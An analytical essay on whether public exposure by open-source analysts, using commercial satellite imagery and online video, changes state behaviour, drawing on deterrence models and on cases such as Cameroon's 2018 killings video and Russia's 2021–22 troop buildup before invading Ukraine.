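# Whether public exposure by open-source analysts changes state behavior

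## What open-source exposure is and what would count as an effect

Open-source exposure occurs when analysts outside government publicly reveal something that a state has concealed or denied, such as a missile base, a uranium plant, troops near a border or a mass killing. These open-source analysts draw conclusions about security matters from publicly or commercially available information. Satellite images are their best-known source, but they also use social media videos, ship-tracking signals and company records. Until the 1990s only a few governments could photograph a foreign military site from space in much detail, but now private individuals can buy such images.

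Early observers expected this to change how states behave. Defense One (2016), a US military affairs outlet, predicted that transparency would make it harder for governments to pursue policies that violate international norms. That prediction covers several separate claims: fear of discovery might keep a state from starting a violation, discovery might make it stop, or someone else might punish it. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a state that changes course after an exposure may have been about to do so anyway.

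### The analysts

Open-source analysts vary widely. In *Public Open Source Analysis and Intelligence*, Ashdown (2022) describes a range from a person who studies Google Earth at home after work and posts the results on Twitter to teams of academics, journalists and former military imagery analysts who work with satellite companies and publish reports that make international news. University centers, think tanks such as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, human rights groups such as Amnesty International, and networks that grew out of volunteer work fall in between. Bellingcat, the most famous of those networks, identified Russian military intelligence officers involved in the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in England. In *The rise of open-source intelligence*, Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi (2025) cite that case as evidence that such work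 can uncover state secrets about as well as traditional spying.

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a United Nations guide for investigators from OHCHR, counts information as open if a member of the public can observe, buy or request it without special legal status or unauthorized access. Open information is therefore not always free or easy to use, and it includes radar images that few people can afford and even fewer can interpret. Hacked and leaked data are borderline, and some groups use them while others forbid it.

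Analysts mostly choose their own subjects, for reasons that Ashdown says range from curiosity to ideology to money. Nobody supervises them the way a legislature supervises an intelligence agency, and the quality of their work varies widely. Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi describe a social media account with more than 500,000 followers that presented a satellite image of clouds and their shadows over a desert as craters from Iranian missiles in Israel. Mistakes like that give a guilty state an easy way to dismiss accurate findings later.

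### How analysts make a finding

Most findings begin with a lead, such as a tip, an odd shape on an image, a line in a procurement record or a viral video. The analyst then has to establish where and when something happened and who did it. Analysts usually find the location through geolocation, which Toler's *Verifying Videos and Images*, a Bellingcat training handout, explains as matching identifiable features in a picture to the same features in another picture or a satellite image. They often find the date by comparing images of the same spot over time. For example, they can date a building's appearance to between the last archived satellite image without it and the first image with it. Establishing who carried out an act, called attribution, is generally the hardest part.

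An investigation by the BBC's investigative unit Africa Eye shows the steps in order. In July 2018 a video spread online in which soldiers led away two women and two young children, blindfolded them and shot them. Cameroon's government called it fake. Ben Strick, one of the investigators, told the Global Investigative Journalism Network that the team compared the ridgeline behind the soldiers with Google Earth. A tip pointed them to the area around Zelevet, a small town near the Nigerian border, according to Poynter, and the path, trees and buildings there matched those in the video.

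The team then used two buildings to date the video roughly. Columbia Journalism Review reported that one had walls in the video but none in satellite images from November 2014, and that another building in the video disappeared after February 2016. The team used shadows to narrow the range to between 20 March and 5 April 2015. The ratio of a man's height to the length of his shadow gives the sun's angle above the horizon, and the shadow's direction gives the sun's bearing. At a known place, that combination occurs only in certain weeks of the year. The team went on to identify three of the soldiers who fired.

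Analysts can even use pictures from a party to the conflict if they check them. In May 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that Iranian attacks on 15 American military sites in the Gulf had damaged at least 228 structures and items of equipment. The newspaper started with 128 satellite images that Iranian state-affiliated media had published. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, notes that it compared 109 of them with images from Sentinel-2, a European civil satellite program.

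Publication is the last step, and it cannot be undone. An analyst who posts a finding has almost no control over who uses it or for what purpose.

### From government monopoly to commercial sale

Satellite photography began as a secret shared only among people with security clearance. The United States flew 145 reconnaissance missions between 1959 and 1972 under a program called CORONA, and the first successful one covered 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, according to CSIS's *Responding to OSINT* (OSINT stands for open-source intelligence).

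Richelson (2012), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery and National Security*, traces how the monopoly ended. In 1972 the United States launched Landsat, a civilian satellite whose images outsiders could order, but tried to keep the resolution at 33 feet or worse for security reasons. Resolution is roughly the size of the smallest patch of ground an image shows separately, so at 33 feet a truck fills less than one dot. France's SPOT satellite offered 33-foot images from 1986, good enough to show missile sites in Saudi Arabia, and the Soviet Union soon began selling pictures from its own spy satellites, some with about 20-foot resolution.

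The US government could not stop foreigners from selling satellite images and did not want American firms to lose the market, so a presidential directive of March 1994 let them compete. In September 1999 a US company launched IKONOS, with a resolution of about 2.7 feet. By 2012 the best commercial satellite had reached 18 inches, enough to recognize the shape of a truck. Private groups were by then using such images to study North Korean prison camps, atrocities in Sudan and nuclear sites in Iran, Syria and Pakistan.

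The United States loosened its rules further in 2020, limiting most special restrictions on the most capable satellites to three years. In July 2023 regulators removed 39 of these restrictions, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses*. Governments still have some shutter control, meaning they can limit what commercial satellites photograph or sell. In 2001, for instance, the United States bought all of IKONOS's imaging capacity over Afghanistan.

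### Exposure and official disclosure

Governments also publish things that other states want to hide. Official disclosure is a government's release of secret intelligence, such as Britain's regular public updates on the war in Ukraine. It can look much like open-source exposure, with the same annotated satellite image on front pages, but the two differ in ways that matter for their effects.

A government that discloses information has weighed the publicity against the risk of revealing its sources, and it can often follow up with sanctions or military force. An open-source analyst has no secrets to protect and no means to punish, but offers evidence that anybody can check and may have no stake in the dispute. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021), in *Private Eyes in the Sky*, call the choice of whether, when and how to release sensitive information about foreign actors the "disclosure decision",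 and argue that governments no longer control it alone. An analyst can publish facts that officials would rather keep quiet, including ones that embarrass the analyst's own government.

Open-source work is not always fully independent of governments. Analysts move in and out of government jobs, some take government funding, and an official can hint to a journalist where to look. In these cases, the publication is still an exposure, but some of its influence may come from the government behind it.

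### What would count as an effect

Deterrence means persuading an actor not to begin something by making it expect harmful consequences, while compellence means persuading it to stop or undo something it has already begun. Discussions of exposure often use "deter" for both, which causes confusion because analysts usually find a silo or a prison camp after construction has begun, when it is too late to deter that project. Exposure might still compel the state to abandon the project, or deter it from starting another. Troop buildups are the main exception, since analysts can see the preparations before the attack.

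Compellence requires more of a government than deterrence does, because the government must back down in public after spending the money. It is also fairly easy to see when it works, because the state stops digging or lets inspectors in. Successful deterrence leaves almost no visible evidence, because no image can show a base that a state decided not to build. A list of known exposures will therefore tend to understate deterrence, but that doesn't justify assuming that a large amount of it goes unseen.

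After an exposure, the outcome may be any of the following, and sometimes more than one:

- Reversal. Cameroon dismissed the 2018 video as "fake news" and later arrested seven soldiers.
- Delay. Iran suspended uranium enrichment in 2003, the year after outsiders revealed its plant at Natanz, and resumed it in 2006.
- Negotiation. Iran agreed to that suspension in talks with Britain, France and Germany.
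- A penalty from a third party (a government, legislature, court or company other than the exposed state), or at least a step toward one. The Gambia brought a genocide case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice, relying on UN reports that drew partly on open-source material.
- Better concealment. During the 2026 war with Iran, journalists used commercial images to show more damage to US bases than Washington had acknowledged. The US government asked satellite companies to restrict such images, giving Iranian targeting as the reason, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026).
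- Open defiance. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 after commercial satellites had photographed its troops massing at the border.
- No visible change. Commercial images identified thirteen hidden North Korean missile bases in 2018, and the country's arsenal went on growing.

If a state responds to exposure by hiding its activity better, that counts as an effect, even if the analyst wanted the opposite. Press coverage and shifts in public opinion do not count on their own. In survey experiments, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos found that commercial satellite images change public opinion and can weaken or strengthen the influence of what a government tells its public. This is good evidence that exposure can affect the public, but the public must still influence its leaders, who must then influence the exposed state.

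An exposure does not necessarily cause the outcome that follows it. To judge how much it contributed, it helps to ask whether governments already knew about the conduct, who could punish it, and what changed that would not have changed anyway.

If foreign intelligence services already had sharper images, publication gave them no new facts, so any effect must have come from the publicity or from people who lacked the secret images. The question about punishment matters because an analyst cannot impose a sanction or make an arrest. Somebody else must be able and willing to do so, and a government with leverage over an ally may prefer not to use it. The last question is what would have happened if the exposure had not been published. It is the hardest of the three, and adding more cases does not solve it, partly because the worst offenders are exposed most, so exposed and unexposed states differ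 from the start.

These questions make Cameroon a less clear success than it first appears. The army presumably knew where its own men had been before the BBC reported it, but outsiders added proof that the government's denial was false. Cameroon's military courts had the power to punish, and the United States had less direct power through its leverage. But the United States also had a reason to hold back: The Intercept (2018) quoted a description of Cameroon as a "vital" American counterterrorism partner.

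The BBC investigation, the most celebrated piece of analysis in the case, cannot have caused the arrests, because it was published on 24 September 2018 and the government had announced them in August. Amnesty International UK's *Cameroon* (2019) describes how the announcement came after the video had gone viral and Amnesty had published evidence that the soldiers were Cameroonian. The BBC's work may still have made the prosecution harder to drop. In September 2020 a military court sentenced four soldiers to ten years in prison and a fifth to two. Human Rights Watch (2020) said that the sentences broke a norm of impunity for military abuses, but criticized the court for holding the trial behind closed doors. Imprisoning five men for one killing is a real change, but it does not show whether other soldiers in the region killed fewer civilians afterward. Holding the trial in secret also made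 it a poor warning to them.

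## What publication adds to what governments already know

In the simplest model, a government goes ahead with a secret program if *V* > *p* × *C*, where *V* is the program's value to the state, *p* is the chance of exposure, and *C* is the severity of the consequences others would impose after an exposure. Open-source analysts can raise *p*, but they have little influence over *C*.

Suppose that *V* is 10. If *C* is 2, raising the chance of exposure, *p*, from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the expected loss from 0.6 to 1.8, and the state carries on as before. Whenever *C* is smaller than *V*, even certain exposure will not deter the state. If *C* is 12, the same change raises the expected loss from 3.6 to 10.8, which is just enough to deter it. The state is not deterred until *p* passes 10/12, or about 0.83, so analysts could go from finding a third of such programs to four fifths of them without deterring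 it.

This condition leaves out money already spent. Suppose the program costs 4 to build, *C* is 12 and *p* is 0.6. Before construction, the state compares a value of 10 with 11.2 (4 + 0.6 × 12) and decides not to start. Once it has spent the 4, it compares 10 with 7.2 and finishes the program. So a risk of exposure that would have prevented a program may be too small to stop it halfway. After exposure, the state can't undo the damage to its reputation by stopping, so only penalties that would end if it complied give it a reason to stop.

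A state can also spend money to lower *p*. Suppose *C* is 12 and *p* is 0.9, so the state would normally hold back, but tunnels and camouflage costing 3 would cut *p* to 0.4. Its expected cost would fall from 10.8 to 7.8, including the spending on concealment, and the program would be worth running. If *C* were only 2, the same measures would save 1 and cost 3, so the state wouldn't bother. Heavy concealment therefore suggests that a state fears somebody's reaction, though it may also bury a missile base to protect it from bombs.

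Rival governments may already know about a program, in which case the effect of exposing it depends on how much of the punishment comes from the publicity itself. Suppose that foreign governments would impose 8 of the 12 units of punishment based on their own secret intelligence, and that only the other 4 depend on publicity. If their spies have a 0.9 chance of finding the program, the state already faces an expected punishment of 7.2. Raising the chance of public exposure from 0.3 to 0.9 then increases the total from 8.4 to 10.8, which is enough to deter the state. If publicity added only 1 unit instead of 4, the total would rise from 7.5 to 8.1 and the program would continue.

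### What changes when a secret becomes public

Publication can make a fact common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. Before publication, ten governments may each know about a weapons program without being sure what the others know, so each can act as if it doesn't know and avoid explaining why it did nothing. That is much harder once the program has been front-page news.

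Officials have treated this difference as real. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, warned publicly in 1960 that Israel might acquire nuclear weapons, and by 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had one. Yet in a memo that July, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson 2018) quotes the memo as evidence that Washington wanted to keep a widely suspected fact from becoming an established one.

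Publication also makes denial harder. CSIS's *Bad Idea*, an essay on surveillance and deterrence, explains that Western governments hesitate to blame a country without some form of proof, and their rivals create just enough uncertainty to delay the accusation. Evidence that anyone can check removes that reason for delay. Publication can also free officials to talk. In 2021, after private analysts found missile silos under construction in China, US Strategic Command all but confirmed the finding on Twitter. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos wrote in Good Authority, a political science website, that the command had probably known for a long time. They suggested that Washington may have kept quiet to protect its intelligence sources, or to avoid pressure at home for a tougher policy. Once outsiders had published their images, the military could confirm the finding without revealing how it collected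 its own intelligence.

A guilty state can still deny everything once the evidence is public, and CSIS notes that adversaries tend to dismiss commercial evidence as fake. But undecided people will no longer believe the denial.

Publication reaches voters, both at home and in allied countries. In *Intelligence and Strategic Communication*, a report for a NATO research center, Nilsson (2025) points out that governments usually share intelligence with a small circle of foreign officials, whereas a public release also reaches those officials' citizens. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos used survey experiments to test how satellite images affect support for leaders and their foreign policies, and found that the effect depended on what the image showed.

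Public pressure can help a leader who wants confrontation when an image confirms a threat, or hurt a leader whose official claim an image contradicts. The experiments probably overstate how often this happens, because researchers show participants the images, while most voters will never look at a report on missile silos.

### How publicity can weaken a rule

Carnegie and Carson make the best case against exposure, describing two ways in which publicizing violations can weaken rules. They note that most scholars of international institutions have assumed that publicity strengthens rules by helping states punish the violator and reassuring everyone else that they will hear about cheating.

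Learning about other states' violations can make a state more likely to break a rule in two ways. The first is called the pessimism mechanism. A state that believes almost everyone obeys a rule expects a harsh reaction if it breaks it. If it learns that many others are breaking the rule, it expects a milder reaction and has less reason to comply. Sociologists had made this argument about ordinary life decades before it was applied to states, and later studies found similar effects in settings from tax compliance to juvenile gangs. The second is the threat mechanism, in which a state that learns of a neighbor's secret weapons program may start its own in self-defense.

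Their formal model has three states: an enforcer with good intelligence, a violator, and a bystander that has obeyed the rule so far. The enforcer detects the violation and decides whether to publish it. It wants as many states as possible to comply, and it is slightly worse off if it hides a violation. If pressure would make the violator give up, both other states comply after publication. If the violator won't give up and the bystander would copy it, publication leaves neither complying, so the enforcer can keep the bystander in compliance only by hiding the violation. The enforcer therefore hides a violation only when it can't reverse it and expects others to follow.

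Hiding a bomb can work even if the bystander has suspicions. Suppose the bystander values keeping to the rule at 3, having a bomb at 2, and matching an armed rival at a further 2. It will arm if it knows its rival has armed (4 against 3) and hold back if it knows its rival has not (2 against 3). If it is unsure, it will hold back as long as it thinks the rival is probably unarmed. A convincing satellite image showing that the rival has armed could therefore lead the bystander to arm too.

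Carnegie and Carson's mathematics supports only the threat mechanism. For simplicity, they assume that a state's reward for complying does not depend on how many others comply, but the pessimism mechanism requires that it does. Their evidence for the pessimism mechanism comes from declassified documents, such as a State Department memo warning that a known Israeli bomb would make other capable countries more likely to build their own.

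Using such documents, they examined 13 secret nuclear programs that were active after the negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States concealed what it knew about five of them: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. In all five cases, American officials thought the program was irreversible and other states were likely to respond by seeking nuclear weapons too. The United States publicized the other eight. It had strong leverage over South Korea, for example, including $225 million a year in military aid, and South Korea suspended its weapons program in December 1976. The United States publicized Brazil's program even though Brazil resisted American pressure, because officials saw little danger that its neighbors would react by building a bomb.

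The pattern fits the theory in every case, though Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that other motives could explain the silence about Pakistan. They also consider whether Washington was simply protecting its allies, and answer that neither India nor Iraq was one.

This is strong evidence of what American officials believed, but weaker evidence that they were right. The study classified countries by the officials' predictions of who would back down and who would react, and those predictions weren't always correct. It also counted private sharing with other governments as publicity. In South Korea's case, the United States quietly consulted possible nuclear suppliers and leaked to newspapers, which is very different from an analyst posting images publicly.

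Israel offers a rough test of the officials' fears. The *New York Times* reported in July 1970 that the United States assumed Israel had a bomb or the parts for one. No Arab state has built a nuclear weapon since then, although Iraq and Libya tried. But Israel never officially confirmed that it had the bomb, so Kissinger's worst case, an openly declared arsenal, did not happen. An analyst's report may likewise be less dangerous than an official announcement, because it leaves the state's own position unconfirmed.

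Carnegie and Carson also describe a serious drawback of secrecy. If states know that the enforcer sometimes hides violations, they can't take its silence as evidence that others are complying, and they may arm against programs that don't exist. A monitor that reports everything would reassure them. Independent analysts are closer to that than any government, since they have no regime to manage and tend to publish whatever they find. But this also means they will publish violations that nobody can reverse.

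### Secrets that rivals keep for each other

Governments sometimes help keep an adversary's secret. Soviet pilots fought American pilots for two years during the Korean War, as Arbitter recounts in a *Book Review* (2020) for the Small Wars Journal. The Soviet pilots wore Chinese uniforms, flew planes with Chinese markings and had orders to speak Korean on the radio, according to a historian interviewed by American RadioWorks. The Americans soon heard them speaking Russian. But the US government also kept the secret, and the story came out only about half a century later, when it declassified intelligence documents, according to Lawfare.

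Austin Carson, who co-wrote the nuclear study, explained this behavior in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) and a later book, *Secret Wars*. Both superpowers wanted to keep the war limited. If Americans had learned that Soviet pilots were killing their airmen, many would have demanded retaliation against the Soviet Union itself. Secrecy protects leaders from hawkish publics, as ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* describes the argument, and also signals to the other side that the intervention will stay limited. Carson uses the term "backstage" for the hidden area where rivals can fight and send such signals. In the 1980s, for example, the Reagan administration sent more advanced weapons to Afghan insurgents fighting the Soviet army but still concealed some of its activities to prevent escalation, according to Preble. Preble notes that the warring parties usually know who is involved,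 so the secrecy mostly keeps this information from the public.

Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos observed in their Good Authority article that commercial satellites leave governments less room to act out of public view. During the Cuban missile crisis, they noted, government control of the photographs helped President Kennedy keep the first days of the crisis secret, in the middle of a congressional election campaign. If images of a rival country's missiles appeared first on social media, a president would have less time to think before voters demanded a response.

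Still, exposure does not force anyone to escalate. ISSF reviewers note that governments sometimes refuse to acknowledge an intervention even when it is common knowledge, and an official "no comment" may leave room for restraint. The argument also applies mainly to clashes between powerful states, so it is not a reason to keep quiet about a prison camp or a government's massacre of its own citizens.

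### Whether being watched is enough

A more hopeful theory is that states are less likely to attempt opportunistic aggression if they know that others are always watching and can publicize what they do. Mahnken, Sharp and Kim (2020), from a Washington defense think tank, make this argument in *Deterrence by Detection*. They proposed keeping 92 existing drones over six areas in Europe and Asia, including the Taiwan Strait and the Black Sea, at a cost of about $1.4 billion a year. The drones would be deliberately easy to see. They wouldn't have to catch everything, because a leader who merely thinks that discovery is likely may decide that an attack is too risky.

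This proposal combines two effects. Early warning gives the defender time to move forces, which makes the attack less likely to succeed and so lowers *V*. Publicity damages the attacker's reputation, which raises *C*. Open-source analysts can contribute to both, but early warning helps only if an army is ready to respond, and most of the military value comes from that response.

Supporters can cite a few encouraging cases. In November 2022 the United States released intelligence suggesting that Iran might attack Saudi Arabia or Iraq, and no attack followed. In February 2023 it announced that China was considering sending lethal aid to Russia, and the next month the Pentagon said it had seen no such weapons transferred for use in Ukraine. But *The Fallacy of "Deterrence by Detection"* (Trachtenberg 2023) cites reports that Chinese companies shipped Russia computer chips, fighter jet parts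 and enough gunpowder for at least 80 million rounds of ammunition. China may have held back the most visible weapons and let companies supply less conspicuous goods, or it may never have intended to send the weapons. As Nilsson notes, outsiders rarely see how the other side made its decision.

Critics reply that detection is necessary but not sufficient. The problem, according to CSIS, is the lack of a credible will to respond: China built islands in the South China Sea in plain view, and Russia denied repeated operations and faced limited consequences. Surveillance can even backfire if it misses something, because the other side learns that it can act unseen.

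Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, relies mainly on Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which went ahead after months of publicity about the troop buildup. He also gives two examples from arms control. In the first, the United States publicly accused Russia of deploying a cruise missile that violated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia denied it, accused the United States of cheating and kept deploying the missile until the United States left the treaty in 2019. The second is the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which violated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. Trachtenberg says exposure deterred nothing there, but that example is less clear, because the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

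The simple cost condition explains these failures better than the theory of detection. In each case *p* was already close to 1, so more observation could raise it almost no further. Even Trachtenberg acknowledges that disclosure can do some good without deterring, such as by forcing Russia to change its tactics and disrupting its propaganda.

### What each view predicts

More than one of these theories can be right, since an exposure might embarrass a government into acting against another country and also push that country's neighbor to arm. But the theories lead to different expectations about who will change their behavior and when.

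| View | What should follow an exposure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost condition | Restraint only where someone can impose costs greater than the program's value; elsewhere, business as usual or better hiding | States give up valuable programs although nobody threatens a penalty |
| Common knowledge | Governments that already knew, and had done nothing, act soon after publication | Informed governments stay passive even when the story is famous |
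| Publicity weakens rules (Carnegie and Carson) | Rivals break the same rule when nobody can reverse the original violation | Exposures of irreversible programs lead to no imitation, even in tense regions |
| Tacit secrecy between rivals | Publics demand retaliation and limited conflicts become harder to contain | Leaders acknowledge the exposed operation and still keep the conflict limited |
| Deterrence by detection | Fewer violations wherever observation is constant and visible, even without new penalties | Closely watched states go ahead anyway |

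## Russia's 2021–22 troop buildup and the failure to deter invasion

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, although civilian analysts had followed its troop movements for almost a year and the American and British governments had described the plan in public for weeks. The invasion is hard to reconcile with the view that being watched restrains a state. The exposure was also unusual because Russia denied the purpose of its troops but, US intelligence officials told The Intercept (2022), did little to conceal them.

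### The spring buildup

In late March 2021, videos appeared online of trains and trucks carrying military equipment toward Ukraine. Russia had announced no exercise that would explain the movements. In *Online videos and satellite imagery show Russian military equipment arrival in Crimea*, Sheldon (2021), of the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes how Twitter users traced the trains using commercial freight-tracking services, which list the sender and destination. One train carried heavy mortars from Ingushetia, in the North Caucasus, to a freight station in Crimea. Another brought units of the 76th Airborne Division, one of the most combat-ready in the Russian army.

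Satellite images then showed where the units had camped. Infrared images color vegetation bright red, so freshly disturbed ground stood out at the Opuk training range in Crimea. Sharper commercial images showed tents and vehicles there in clusters, some a kilometer long. On 8 April a *New York Times* journalist published images from the American satellite company Maxar that showed hundreds of military vehicles near Voronezh, a Russian city northeast of Ukraine.

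Moscow replied that it could move troops wherever it liked within Russia and that the troops threatened nobody. On 13 April the defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, acknowledged the movements for the first time, calling them a readiness check involving two armies and three airborne formations. In *The Russian and Ukrainian Spring 2021 War Scare* (CSIS, 2021), the Ukrainian analyst Mykola Bielieskov argues that Shoigu was exaggerating. Almost 87,000 Russian troops were near Ukraine before the buildup, and the total reached 100,000 to 120,000, so Russia had added at most about 33,000. Two full armies alone would have added at least 40,000. Bielieskov concludes that Shoigu probably wanted the force to look more threatening than it was.

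On 22 April Shoigu declared the exercise a success and ordered the troops back to their bases by 1 May. But he left heavy weapons at the Pogonovo range, about 100 miles from the Ukrainian border, for another exercise later that year, as Isachenkov (2021) reported in *Russia orders troop pullback, but keeps weapons near Ukraine*. Ukraine estimated in June that only 12,000 troops had left.

Exposure may have added a little to the pressure for this withdrawal, since Western governments had seen the images and urged the Kremlin to pull back, but the withdrawal can be explained without it. Bielieskov thinks Russia was mainly trying to warn the new Biden administration not to bring Ukraine closer to NATO. A warning only works if people notice it, so publicity would have helped Russia deliver that message. Washington considered an extra $100 million in military aid for Ukraine during the crisis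 and decided against it, and in June Biden met Putin at a summit in Geneva. Russia had therefore gained something by the time it sent some of its soldiers home, and it had kept much of its equipment in place.

Russia's partial withdrawal left vehicles behind, which shortened the preparations for any later attack. Conflict Intelligence Team (2021), a group of Russian open-source investigators, pointed out that moving the vehicles from Siberia had taken several weeks, while their crews could return within days.

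### What analysts saw from October to February

Radar satellite images showed the vehicle park at Pogonovo gradually emptying during October. Videos showed military vehicles massed around a nearby railway station. The Conflict Intelligence Team used railcar records to trace three trains apparently heading for Yelnya, a Russian town about 160 miles north of the Ukrainian border. At the end of the month the *Washington Post* reported that American and European officials were worried about a new buildup. On 1 November journalists published Maxar images of tanks and artillery at Yelnya.

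The analysts who knew these units best were cautious. The Conflict Intelligence Team found the movements worrying but saw less activity than in spring and no clear evidence of preparations for an offensive. Konrad Muzyka, a specialist on the Russian military, wrote in Rochan Consulting's *Russian land forces' movements in October* that an invasion was "presently unlikely." He noticed that the new arrivals at Yelnya kept their equipment apart from the local tank regiment's, and suspected they were on their way to fill a 500 km gap in Russia's defenses near Latvia. In *Force monitoring indicates developing situation on Ukrainian border*, Cranny-Evans and Bullock of the defense publisher Janes judged the movements to be outside the army's normal cycle but saw no obvious sign that escalation was imminent. Ukraine's own military intelligence agency said the troops were making planned movements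 after training, according to the American military news site Coffee or Die (2021).

These judgments were reasonable in early November, when much of the force had yet to arrive. By mid-December the evidence was more alarming. DFRLab's *Russia continues to expand military presence near Ukraine border* (2021) described a new camp near Kursk, trains carrying equipment from brigades based near St. Petersburg, and vehicles moving toward Belarus, although it found no evidence that any had entered Belarus. Later satellite images in The Economist's *Ukraine and Russia* showed a huge camp at a disused airfield in Crimea and a suspected field hospital. By then Russia had a large force in Belarus, officially for a joint exercise, and had troops on three sides of Ukraine.

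On the last night before the invasion, a small team led by Jeffrey Lewis, a professor at the Middlebury Institute in California, saw signs on Google Maps that the attack was beginning. Two days earlier, the team had obtained a radar image of Russian armored vehicles in columns near Belgorod, across the border from Kharkiv. At 3:15 a.m. local time, a traffic jam appeared on the road there and crept toward the border. Lewis told Vice, in *Google Maps Live Traffic Showed the Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, that the signal almost certainly came from the phones of ordinary drivers held up by the army. He needed the earlier radar image to know what the jam meant. *A California professor says he spotted Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (Musumeci, 2022) reports that the team spotted the jam hours before Putin announced the attack, but by then no warning could have affected the decision to invade.

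### What the American and British governments disclosed

Western governments knew about the buildup independently of open-source analysts on Twitter. US officials say that their agencies had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership and had concluded by October 2021 that a major attack was likely. The US first warned Russia privately. In November, the CIA director, William Burns, and the US ambassador told Nikolai Patrushev, a hardline adviser to Putin, that the US knew about the plans and that the West would respond severely (Massicot 2023).

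The public disclosures began in December. A US official described a plan for up to 175,000 troops to attack as soon as January, and said about 70,000 were in place but lacked the support units they would need, according to CBS News' *U.S. warns of possible Russian invasion of Ukraine with 175,000 troops*. In January the British government accused Russia of planning to install a puppet government in Kyiv. American officials later said Russia was preparing a fake video of casualties to justify an attack. A week before the invasion, Britain's head of defense intelligence published a map of Russia's likely invasion routes. On 18 February, Biden said he was convinced that Russia would attack within days.

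*Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond* (Harrington, 2022) notes that open sources gave plenty of information about Russia's capabilities but much less about its intentions, which officials tried to supply through their disclosures. For example, satellite images could show tanks at Yelnya but not a plan to replace the Ukrainian government.

Outsiders could check open-source evidence of Russian tanks for themselves. Dylan and Maguire (2022), in *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, point out that most official releases, however, gave conclusions without the underlying evidence, apart from satellite images and confidential briefings to journalists. That was a problem for governments whose claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 had proved false. Washington also withheld raw intercepts from many European allies, which made them more suspicious.

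Open-source analysis and government warnings each made the other easier to believe. In *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence*, Huminski (2023) describes open-source analysts as an outside check on what officials said about troop movements. Jim Hockenhull, Britain's former defense intelligence chief, compared open-source material to a screen onto which his staff could project their assessments. In turn, a government warning about an invasion plan gave readers a reason to take blurry videos of trains seriously.

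Images confirming that tanks were at Yelnya did not confirm that Putin had approved a fake video, and a government could use accurate pictures to make an unsupported claim about motives seem more credible. The American claims about the invasion proved right, but the images could not have established that. Huminski adds that open-source confirmation was much less persuasive in Russia, China, India and the wider Global South, where many people could dismiss groups such as Bellingcat as arms of Western intelligence.

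### Why visible troops did not reveal intent

A convincing bluff requires moving many of the same tanks as a real attack. Suppose an observer puts the chance of a Russian invasion at 20%. If tanks would appear near the border in 95% of real attacks and 80% of bluffs, seeing them raises the estimate only to about 23%. Field hospitals are more informative because a bluff can usually do without them. If hospitals would appear in 80% of real attacks and 20% of bluffs, seeing them as well raises the estimate to about 54%.

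Dylan and Maguire make this argument without numbers, asking why Russia would mobilize field hospitals, bridging units and spare ammunition on such a scale for a bluff. Rob Lee, a military analyst at King's College London, told The Economist that armies sometimes set up field hospitals for exercises, but that having them in several regions around Ukraine was abnormal. US officials also watched for medical supplies, including blood.

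Even good evidence did not persuade officials who thought an invasion would be irrational. French military intelligence had a clear picture of the buildup, according to Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*. But it expected that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia would choose something else. Russia did suffer heavy losses, which American officials privately estimated at 300,000 casualties by August 2023. The French mistake was to assume that Putin had made the same calculation. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service reportedly told CIA director William Burns just before the attack that Russia would not invade, and he was in Ukraine for talks when the invasion began.

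Ukraine's government was skeptical too. Zelensky reportedly told Biden that Russia would not invade, and one of his intelligence advisers thought until the last moment that Putin was bluffing. Ukrainian commanders who expected fighting mostly expected it in the eastern Donbas region, where it had been going on since 2014. They thought the troops north of Kyiv were a diversion, and when the invasion began, Russian forces there outnumbered the defenders by 12 to 1.

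Putin may not have made up his mind until very late, in which case nobody could have detected a firm decision in December. According to The Intercept, the CIA reported through January that he was still undecided, and US agencies became convinced only in February that he had decided. Massicot, however, writes that Burns and the ambassador returned from their November trip and told Biden that Moscow had decided. The two accounts may be compatible if Putin had settled on a plan but had not yet given the final order. The timing matters for judging deterrence, because if he had decided by November, the public campaign had to reverse a decision, but if he was undecided until February, it had months to influence him and still failed.

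### Why the threats failed

British Prime Minister Boris Johnson presented the disclosures in January as a first step in a strategy of "credible deterrence," according to Security Outlines' *Disclosing Classified Information as a Weapon*. Russia already knew that others could see its army, so the disclosures' success depended on the consequences it expected to face if it attacked.

Western leaders mainly threatened economic penalties, and there was reason to doubt these would be severe. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that Washington had trouble getting Germany to halt Nord Stream 2, a new gas pipeline from Russia, and that Italy worried about losing gas supplies during an energy crisis. The Western response to Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 had also been slow and limited. In the autumn of 2021, the Biden administration was reluctant to increase arms shipments to Ukraine quickly.

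Moscow may have believed the threats and still expected to gain more than it lost. When Burns warned Patrushev, Patrushev did not argue about sanctions. Burns took his manner as a sign of confidence that the Russian army could achieve what it wanted. The invasion plan reflected the same confidence. Gustafson and colleagues write that Russian forces had supplies for only about four days and that soldiers packed dress uniforms for a victory parade. A leader who expects to take Kyiv in three days has less reason to fear weapons deliveries that would take weeks, and he may hope that other countries will lose interest in sanctions once the war is over.

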